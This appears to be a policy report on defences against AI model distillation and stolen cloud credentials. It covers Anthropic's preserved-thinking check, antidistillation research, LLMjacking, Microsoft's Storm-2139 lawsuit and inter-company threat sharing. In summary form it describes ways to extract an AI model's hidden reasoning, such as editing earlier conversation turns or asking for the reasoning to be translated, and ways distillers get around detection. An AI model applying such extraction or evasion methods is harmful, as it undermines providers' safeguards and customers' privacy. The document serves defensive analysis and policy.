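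Amazon also has a direct interest in distilling Claude. In July 2026, The Information reported that some Amazon engineers were training smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of Anthropic's models for internal use. From 2027, Amazon will pay Anthropic by the number of tokens processed instead of the hours of computing used. Some Amazon engineers feared that this would raise costs, which an Amazon spokesperson denied.

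A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Amazon has certain rights to use Anthropic's models in this way. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Amazon could also sell the resulting models or use them to improve Nova, its own family of models that competes with Claude. If the report is right, Amazon's engineers may be sending the same sorts of prompts, for much the same reason, as a laboratory that Anthropic would ban. A classifier that read only the prompts could not distinguish between the two. Amazon also sells a distillation service through Bedrock, but it supports only Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models, so customers cannot use it to distil Claude.

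## Anthropic's check on reused reasoning, applied on every platform

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a control called preserved thinking, which limits how customers can reuse Claude's hidden reasoning. The control is part of the service that runs the model, so it also applies to customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It works automatically, so nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider has to read prompts to enforce it.

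### How the check works

Claude reasons before it answers. The API returns the answer with a thinking block, which contains the reasoning in an encrypted form that the customer can't read. With each new request in a conversation, the customer's software sends back the system prompt (the standing instructions), the list of tools that Claude may use, the earlier messages and the thinking blocks. This lets Claude build on its earlier reasoning.

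This arrangement had a weakness. Anthropic explains that by editing the earlier conversation, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

The API now checks that everything before a thinking block is the same as when Claude produced the block, and returns an error if anything has changed. Customers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead. Claude then answers without them, and the response lists which blocks were dropped.

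For some models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, such as another account in the same AWS organisation. If an unlinked account sends the block, the API continues without it. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned therefore loses the reasoning in its stored conversations if it resumes them from a new, unlinked account. The rule also helps honest customers whose conversation logs leak, because the reasoning may contain private information.

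Anthropic also restricts which models can read a reasoning block, because its less capable models have weaker safeguards. According to its *Release notes*, the API drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when a conversation moves to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

### Which accounts it covers

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Checked for edits | Checked for edits | Yes |
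| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Checked for edits | Not checked | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Checked for edits | Not checked | No |

These rules cover accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic started with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse.

The exemption makes old accounts more valuable to resellers. A user can still edit conversations with Opus 5.5 from an account opened in July 2026, but not from one opened in September. Transfer stations already buy accounts in bulk and now have a reason to look for older ones. Anthropic has removed the exemption for its newest Fable and Mythos models, but Opus 5.5 is still worth distilling.

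Aggregators complicate the rules further. OpenRouter normally sends requests through its own accounts, so any exemption based on account age depends on the age of OpenRouter's account. A customer who joined yesterday could benefit from an exemption that OpenRouter has as a long-standing Anthropic customer. Tying reasoning to an account also does not separate OpenRouter's customers from one another.

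The account rule causes more trouble for a transfer station that moves its customers to another account whenever Anthropic bans one. Customers already lose the discount on recently processed text with each move, and with Sonnet 5.5 they also lose Claude's earlier reasoning.

### Anthropic's results

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic said "early evidence" suggested that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, explains that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract.

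Preserved thinking is only one of Anthropic's defences against distillation, and Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) describes two others. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The published reduction is for all the defences combined, so it does not show how much preserved thinking contributed.

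The range is also wide, since a distiller left with 10% of its former data has ten times as much as one left with 1%. If exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, a cut of 90 to 99% would have left between 15 billion and 380 billion tokens from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. The comparison is rough, because Lambert's figure covers all the text in an exchange and Anthropic's covers only reasoning, but it suggests that a very large campaign could still collect enough data for fine-tuning after a 90% cut.

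Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Its total would leave out any distiller using a method it has not recognised, making the defences look better than they are.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of innocent requests, a business that sends 850 requests a day would have fewer than one wrongly blocked per day on average. A large share of all blocks could still be mistakes. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is a real attempt to extract reasoning and that the classifier catches every one. In a million requests, it would block 1,000 attempts and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 innocent requests.

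OpenAI has similar protection. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that when a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates measure how often a known set of attacks works, whereas Anthropic's figure measures how much data distillers obtain, so the two cannot be compared directly.

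### Whether hiding the reasoning is enough

Customers who cannot read Claude's full reasoning can still get a summary of it, along with the final answer. In Anthropic's test, the summaries were useful for training a student model, though less so than the full reasoning. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%.

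Outside researchers have found a smaller difference, though they did not test preserved thinking itself. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They had the full reasoning only for Claude and GPT, and in both cases the small models ended up performing about as well as those trained on the full reasoning.

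Student models trained on defended outputs often look weak straight after distillation, which is when most researchers and companies measure them. A real laboratory would continue with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that this closed most of the gap. However, their largest student had only 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics.

In OpenAI's tests on programming and defensive security work, however, students trained on exact reasoning still did better than students trained on summaries after what O'Shei calls "lightweight reinforcement learning". The results may differ because the tasks did, or because OpenAI's summary-trained students had too little further training to catch up. If hidden reasoning matters mainly for long programming and security tasks, preserved thinking protects the skills that developers worry about most. If enough reinforcement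 learning erases the advantage on those tasks too, the control will mostly raise a distiller's costs.

### Costs to honest developers

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps or Claude Code do not have to change anything. Companies that build their own software on the API may have to, because such software often edits earlier parts of a conversation, usually for innocent reasons.

A coding agent that works for hours builds up a conversation too long for the model to handle. Many developers then replace the oldest messages with a summary, which now counts as an edit. Anthropic says this practice is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software. It offers its own summarising feature, and another for changing Claude's tools during a conversation. Both are in beta, and developers on the three clouds have to check whether they are available there.

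Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the data first appeared. If a hospital's software deletes a patient's name from the third message of forty, Claude loses nearly all its reasoning from the conversation so far.

Claude may then have to redo its reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, and recommends it only as a temporary fix. Developers who leave their conversations unchanged may save money, because the API can reuse text it has already processed.

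In January 2026, before preserved thinking existed, a fault made the API reject thinking blocks from customers who used more than one platform. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised them not to mix traffic between Bedrock, Vertex and Anthropic's own API until the company had fixed the fault. For some models, a similar loss is now intentional. If an aggregator switches a conversation from Anthropic to Bedrock because Anthropic's API is down or slow, the model cannot use the old reasoning under the new account. Aggregators can avoid this by keeping each conversation with one host, but switching hosts is part of the service they sell.

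Customers also pay for some of the classifier's mistakes. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attacks more expensive. It costs most honest customers very little, but the mistakes may mainly affect those whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. A company that could read it might stop the agent before it deleted a database. Anthropic already encrypted the reasoning before preserved thinking, but preserved thinking closes a way around the encryption for honest customers as well as distillers.

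### Quietly giving worse answers

In their September advisory, the US security agencies recommended a different approach, in which a provider secretly weakens its answers to suspected distillers. A distiller that does not notice pays for poor training data and may spoil its own model.

Researchers have recently begun to study versions of this under the name antidistillation. In one well-known method, antidistillation sampling, the teacher model favours words that still make sense but would teach less to a small model standing in for the student. This also makes the teacher's own answers worse. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on normal answers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that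 any developer would accept even the 10% loss.

A distiller can also give more weight to the most useful answers it receives. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let a student model do this, and its accuracy against the leading defences was roughly 50% higher than that of a student that weighted all answers equally. Some of the spoiled answers were easy to spot, including one that kept repeating the word "raiding".

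Honest users would see the same faults. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that answered an English question correctly but switched languages partway through its reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that such traces erode users' trust and are statistically distinguishable from normal ones, which helps a distiller filter them out.

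A provider could spare most customers by weakening only the answers it sends to suspects, but the customers it wrongly suspects would then suffer more. A wrongly suspected business that sends 850 requests a day would receive 25,500 weakened answers in a 30-day month. It might blame its own software or pay for more attempts, and it could not appeal because nobody would have told it about the decision.

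Preserved thinking is fairer in this respect because the customer gets an error message or a list of dropped blocks, and Anthropic publishes instructions for fixing the problem. The disadvantage is that a distiller gets the same information.

### What remains for intermediaries

With preserved thinking, intermediaries such as AWS do not have to look for customers who edit conversations to extract reasoning from the newest Claude models. Anthropic can stop these customers without seeing Bedrock's prompts, so the control does not conflict with Amazon's privacy promise.

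The check does not affect requests that never reuse a thinking block. A laboratory that wants Claude to mark 40,000 computer programs can send each one as a separate conversation. Each conversation then has no earlier reasoning to protect, and the final answer contains the mark and the explanation. The same is true of requests for synthetic data or help cleaning a training set.

Leaving useful steps out of final answers would hurt a mathematician who wants a proof as much as a laboratory that wants to train on it. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for distillation across groups of related requests. They say this is difficult to do in real time because the requests come from many accounts in different places. AWS's and OpenRouter's account records could make detection easier.

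Anthropic has urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build defences too, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. It concedes that doing nothing is easier, since defences are expensive and distillers pay for what they use. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, giving up meaningful revenue. At $10 per million tokens, for example, each trillion would be worth $10 million.

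## Stolen cloud credentials and Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

An identity check does little to stop a reseller who steals access from a customer who has already passed it. The account is real, its owner is usually in a permitted country, and the owner gets the bill. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that thieves hijack. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. That summer, Microsoft discovered that a group it now calls Storm-2139 was using its customers' credentials.

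### The Storm-2139 network

An API key works like a password for software. Any program that supplies a valid key can use the models the key's owner pays for. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that some customers' keys on Azure, its cloud, were being used to produce images that its rules prohibit. It investigated and concluded that someone had stolen the keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

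Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model and a relay that passed the requests to Azure with a stolen key. Members of Storm-2139 sold access to others, who made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained all the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that members had collected some keys that customers had accidentally exposed publicly.

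Microsoft noticed the forbidden images before it knew about the credential theft. It later sued three users who did not appear to have made any forbidden content. If everyone in the network had used the models only for programming help, Microsoft's content filters would have had nothing to flag, and the victims' bills might have been the only sign of the theft.

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the company said was important to the operation, and made the case public in January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four people it alleged were the main developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam.

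Microsoft traced other members or users to Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason.

### What victims lose and thieves charge

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes these figures. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific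 region.

Google's figures describe the worst cases, so they do not show what a typical victim loses. They are not limited to Google's own cloud, because the investigators had worked on incidents at several cloud and model providers (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

The thieves increasingly specialise. Some break into accounts, while others run gateways that pool access stolen from many victims and resell it, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These gateways do much the same job as the transfer stations in China's resale market.

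Stolen AI access sells for little compared with the damage it causes. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports that hackers sold unlimited AI access for $60, while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million. At that price, the sellers would have needed about 16,000 customers to take in as much as the victim owed.

Price alone does not show whether access is stolen. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold hijacked access at 40 to 60% below the official price. Many Chinese transfer stations offer larger discounts, partly by sharing subscriptions they have paid for.

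### The October 2026 breaches

A company can have a key stolen without making a mistake. Many companies store keys with platforms that host their software or run their AI agents, and a thief who breaks into one platform may get all its customers' keys.

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz, lists at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October. Read and McCarthy added three more by 3 November. The list includes Fireworks AI, Railway, Lightning AI and the coding tools OpenCode and Warp. The hosting company Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach.

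The public reports describe intruders searching for stored credentials, especially those that gave access to AI. OpenCode and CommandCode both blamed distillation attempts. This is possible, but most of the investigations were unfinished, and Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier linking the attacks. Resellers want the same keys as distillers, so it is impossible to tell from the theft of AI credentials alone who wanted them.

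Wiz traced what happened to two keys stolen from businesses in one of the breaches. In the worse case, the thief left several warning signs before running up a large bill.

| Time | Activity on the stolen key | Why it was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | One test request from a home internet address | The key's normal traffic came from the platform's servers |
| Next four days | A trickle of requests, 14 to 120 a day across the two keys | Requests on the two keys came about a minute apart |
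| After four days | One request to each of many developers' models, then checks of usage limits | A typical application uses only a few models |
| Following 30 hours | About 800,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock | Volume |

About 90% of the 800,000 requests succeeded, and three-quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. The successful requests would have cost roughly $70,000 to $180,000, using Lambert's assumed length per exchange and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. That is consistent with Google's figure of more than $100,000 in a day.

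The thief made no attempt to look like an ordinary customer once the main traffic began. The thief sent as many requests as about 700 average accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June would have sent in 45 days. Using a stolen key quickly makes sense because the thief pays nothing for tokens and expects to lose the key, whereas someone who has bought accounts wants them to last.

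Automated checks could therefore catch this kind of theft more easily than a thinly spread distillation campaign. Each victim could have noticed an unfamiliar address or model, but only a company that could see both accounts, such as Amazon or Wiz, could have noticed that the two accounts' requests were synchronized.

### Who pays the bill

Cloud contracts usually make the provider responsible for protecting its servers and the customer responsible for its own passwords and keys. The customer agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint makes the customer "responsible for any use of the Products" that breaks the agreement. Read literally, this includes use by someone who stole the customer's credentials.

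Microsoft advises customers to replace keys regularly and to remove them from code before publishing it. For software in regular use, it advises against keys and recommends a sign-in system that lets the customer control access by role. According to the complaint, however, keys are the default for most Azure services.

When thieves use stolen credentials, the customer gets the bill first. Microsoft told the court that the thieves had drained paying customers' balances and used tokens those customers had bought. The clauses Microsoft quoted do not promise a refund. A provider can cancel fraudulent charges, but without such a promise the customer has to negotiate or rely on the provider's goodwill.

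The provider in effect makes a sale when a victim pays a fraudulent bill in full, but absorbs the cost of the computing if it cancels the bill. Always covering the loss would give the provider more reason to stop thefts early, though it would give customers less reason to protect their keys.

The October breaches make the division of responsibility less fair, because the cloud contract holds the customer responsible for the key even when a third-party platform lost it. The customer may have a claim against the platform under a separate contract, but a small platform may be unable to pay, particularly if the breach has put it out of business.

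### Safer defaults

Providers could limit the damage by changing customers' default settings. The simplest protection would be a spending cap that stops requests when a customer reaches it. An alert is less effective because someone has to read it. At $100,000 a day, a thief who starts when the staff go home can run up more than $30,000 in eight hours. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, too fast for anyone to respond.

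A spending cap can also cut off a legitimate customer on its busiest day. A provider could reduce this risk by setting the default cap at several times the customer's recent spending and letting the customer raise it. Raising the cap should require a separate approval, so that a thief can't do it with the stolen credentials.

Turning models off by default would protect customers who do not use AI. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide last updated in 2025, advises them to block AI services across their whole organisation and warns that an intruder inside an account may be able to request access to models the owner never enabled. Having models off by default would have done little for most victims of the October breaches, who had given the platforms AI keys because they were already using models.

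Tighter limits on each key would have helped them more. If the key had worked only from the platform's servers, the test request from a home address would have failed. Limiting it to the two or three models the customer used would have stopped the thief from trying the rest. In Wiz's case, the key also allowed requests to be spread across regions, and only about 6% of them hit rate limits. Developers may dislike these restrictions because they have to update them whenever they change servers or models.

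Customers also need records to work out what a thief did. Red Canary says AWS logs the relevant commands by default but saves prompt text only if the customer turns this on. For Azure, Red Canary recommends adding a separate gateway because visibility is otherwise "greatly limited". More detailed logs can be expensive and may contain private information, so a provider could reasonably leave prompt storage off while sending free alerts about new locations and sudden increases in use.

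### Laws against theft and resale

Microsoft's suit over hijacked accounts includes seven claims, one of them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against breaking into computers. Prosecutors can bring charges under this law, and victims who have lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue under it.

Microsoft used RICO, a law against organised crime, to sue over wire fraud and access device fraud, which only prosecutors can charge directly. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, and access device fraud covers trafficking in stolen credentials. RICO lets a business sue over a pattern of such offences and claim triple damages.

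Two more claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Microsoft argues that the group bypassed technical controls on its copyrighted software and supplied others with tools to do the same. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, which at $200 to $2,500 each would bring damages of $500,000 to $6.25 million on each claim. The other claims concern Microsoft's trademark, which appeared in the images' metadata, and interference with its computers and customer contracts.

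Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract. Its customer agreement forbids resale, but the people who had accepted it were the victims of the credential theft. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* reports that in a different case, in May 2026, two defendants had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts themselves. Microsoft included a contract claim in that case.

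The law therefore treats resellers of AI access differently depending on how they get it.

| Source of the access | Contract | Fraud and computer-crime law |
|---|---|---|
| A subscription that the reseller paid for and shared | Breach of the terms | Uncertain, since the developer granted the access |
| Accounts opened with false identities | Breach of the terms | Possible wire fraud and unauthorised access |
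| Stolen keys | Usually no contract with the thief | Unauthorised access, wire fraud and access device fraud |

People who buy stolen access can also be liable. Microsoft sued users as well as suppliers, alleging that they had knowingly taken part. A laboratory that bought answers through a transfer station could reply that it did not know the reseller was using stolen keys, and the other side would have to prove that it did.

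### Suing people in other countries

A US court needs some connection to a defendant before it can hear a case. Microsoft pointed out that the group used .org and .net addresses, which organisations in Virginia administer, and sent images through an Amazon server there. It also argued that the defendants had enough contact with the United States as a whole because they relied on American companies.

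The suit's most immediate benefit was control of the website. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023), in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, explain that American hosting companies generally want a court order before they shut down criminal infrastructure. Hogan-Burney was a manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and Ramsey is a litigation lawyer, so both were defending a strategy they had worked on. A court can issue the order even if the defendants never appear. The plaintiff can also demand records from companies that dealt with the defendants, and Microsoft identified the people behind several aliases through this process and its own investigation.

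When defendants ignore a suit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. A 2021 *Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified people it had sued in 2019. Even defendants who respond may not see the case through. SDNY Blog describes a suit by Google in which two alleged botnet operators persuaded a New York court to cancel an initial default, but the court later entered a default judgment against them.

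A court judgment may not change what someone in another country does. Microsoft's law firm, Cahill, had to obtain a second injunction against three people in Vietnam who had violated the first (Cahill, 2024). They had created hundreds of millions of fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Collecting damages would be particularly difficult in Iran, which has no diplomatic relations with the United States.

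Microsoft's own account also suggests that replacing the stolen keys, rather than suing Storm-2139, stopped the thefts it had found. The company replaced the keys in September 2024, three months before it sued. It warned the court that the group would probably start again if it obtained more keys. The suit did cause trouble within the group. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, while others published the lawyers' personal details.

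Legal scholars Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti have criticised this use of the courts. They argue that judges lack the expertise to assess takedown requests when they hear from only one side, and that the orders can harm bystanders. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that judges handle equally technical disputes every day and that victims cannot wait for better international institutions. They admit that an early Microsoft operation briefly cut off innocent users, but blame how the company carried out the order.

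Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases up to June 2026, reports only the seizure of domains for Storm-2139 and mentions no arrests, convictions or damages. Other operations on the list led to arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt.

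## Sharing warning signs between companies and with government

Wiz could connect two stolen keys in October because it could see the activity on both. This kind of comparison is much harder when a laboratory spreads its requests over several hosts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies spread their campaigns deliberately, "to avoid single-point detection".

### What each host misses

Suppose every host investigates any prompt template that appears in more than 10,000 requests a day. A laboratory wants Claude to grade 40,000 programs a day, so it sends 8,000 to each of five hosts. A single host receiving all 40,000 would have investigated, but none of the five does. They could lower the limit to 5,000, but they would then have to investigate many more honest customers, and the laboratory could add more hosts.

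A laboratory can also query Claude, GPT and Gemini to build a single training set. Each of the three competing developers then holds part of the evidence.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main place for companies to compare evidence is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an agreement to share information voluntarily.

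Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and model weaknesses. Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Threat information can include suspected attackers and technical indicators of their activity. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had shared such information and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

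A week after that update, on the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum published its issue brief on adversarial distillation. The brief gives companies common names for the methods distillers use and the skills they target, such as scientific reasoning, programming and interpreting images. The common names help analysts at different companies compare cases, but the Forum did not set a threshold for suspicion or a procedure for exchanging evidence.

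One method in the brief would be especially hard to recognise from shared examples of suspicious prompts. The laboratory puts the same questions to its own model and to a stronger one, and trains a separate program to tell the two sets of answers apart. The laboratory then trains its own model until the program can no longer tell the difference. The questions can be ordinary ones that don't ask for reasoning or grading.

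On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Forum. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) calls this a strong first step and says the companies would work together to detect and publicly report the theft of proprietary information.

Progress was slow at first. Bloomberg reported the same month that companies were still sharing only limited information about distillation. In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories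 and cloud providers, so direct contacts between companies may have achieved more than the Forum had by then.

All three big cloud providers belong to the Forum, but xAI, start-ups and aggregators do not. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI and to let aggregators such as OpenRouter join its work on distillation. xAI probably has useful evidence, because the security agencies list its model Grok among those that Chinese companies distilled. Its membership could be awkward, though, since Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

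In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) says he would prefer the government to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. CNAS wants both existing and new channels. Companies would exchange signals in real time through an industry forum, while a new centre proposed in the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan would handle wider security matters with federal agencies.

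### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the memorandum names no companies, though Kratsios wrote on X that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies.

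According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios holds that distilled models perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost, but he did not claim that distillation produces a full copy. He also warned that distillers could remove security measures and mechanisms meant to keep a model truthful and ideologically neutral.

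The memorandum makes four commitments on behalf of the government. It does not require a cloud provider or aggregator to do anything.

| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Tell US AI companies about the actors and their tactics | The September advisory named six Chinese companies and described their routes |
| Help companies coordinate their defences | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued no guidance on AI security collaboration by summer 2026 |
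| Develop best practices with industry | The September advisory recommended defences, and an October bill would require further guidance |
| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | The State Department reportedly had diplomats warn other governments in April, and Kratsios accused Moonshot by name in July |

Johnson (2026) covered the July accusation in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that NSTM-4 needs more specific accountability mechanisms and should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

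A public advisory can help a small developer that has no threat analysts, but distillers can read it too. To close a network of accounts, a company needs more specific information, such as who controls a payment card or a group of servers, and needs it before the operator moves on. CNAS suggests that the NSA provide this information through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors and mostly uses unclassified material. Few AI companies have the cleared staff or secure rooms to receive classified intelligence.

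### The bill for NIST guidance

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that is common among developers of open models.

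The bill covers organisations headquartered in one of the four countries or directed by a company based there. An independent reseller in Singapore might not qualify, but NIST's director could designate it. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry to develop standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure, not to exchange details of distillers' accounts.

Harrigan told Johnson that by distilling American models, China could stay six to 12 months behind the United States for "5 to 10% of the spend". That implies spending 10 to 20 times less, a larger saving than Epoch AI's tentative estimate of the saving in computing power.

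Voluntary guidance would be most useful to small developers. CNAS had already called for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write such guidance. It names World Labs and Chai Discovery as companies that distillers might target and that may lack adequate defences. It advises the centre to leave out details of detection methods, because they would show distillers what to avoid. The bill will have to be reintroduced if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

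### Antitrust law

Meserole blamed antitrust law for his members' caution. The law forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing markets or organising certain boycotts. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Telling a competitor about a network of fraudulent accounts would probably pass that test, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. But a company's lawyers have to consider the facts of each case, and an engineer who finds a suspicious network may need to call a counterpart the same afternoon. Getting a formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

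Companies once had the same worry about sharing information on hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that the information was technical and limited, and did not include prices or other competitively sensitive details. Some doubt remained, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes.

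The 2015 act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even while in force, it is a poor fit for distillation, because Congress wrote it for threats such as malware and break-ins. A stolen API key would probably count as such a threat, but a distiller may have paid for its account and sent requests in the normal way.

A new statement from the two agencies would be the quickest remedy, but it would not stop private companies or state governments from suing, so Just Security also calls for legislation. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Both Just Security articles were written by people connected with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the bill and supports it.

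The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies only when they share information in good faith to deal with listed AI security risks, according to a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff. These risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that poses a significant threat to national security. A company that was sued would have to prove that it met these conditions. Companies would also need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for other purposes. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

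The list of countries could cause a problem in practice. A company that finds 500 suspicious accounts often does not know who controls them, which is one reason to ask other companies. If the accounts turn out to belong to a start-up in Texas, the company would have to rely on having honestly suspected that a covered country was behind them. Cautious lawyers might therefore want to review each exchange.

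It is unclear how much the bill would increase sharing. Several leading developers have suggested for years that antitrust law discourages cooperation, but Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that backs the bill, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists Google as a supporter but none of the Forum's other five members.

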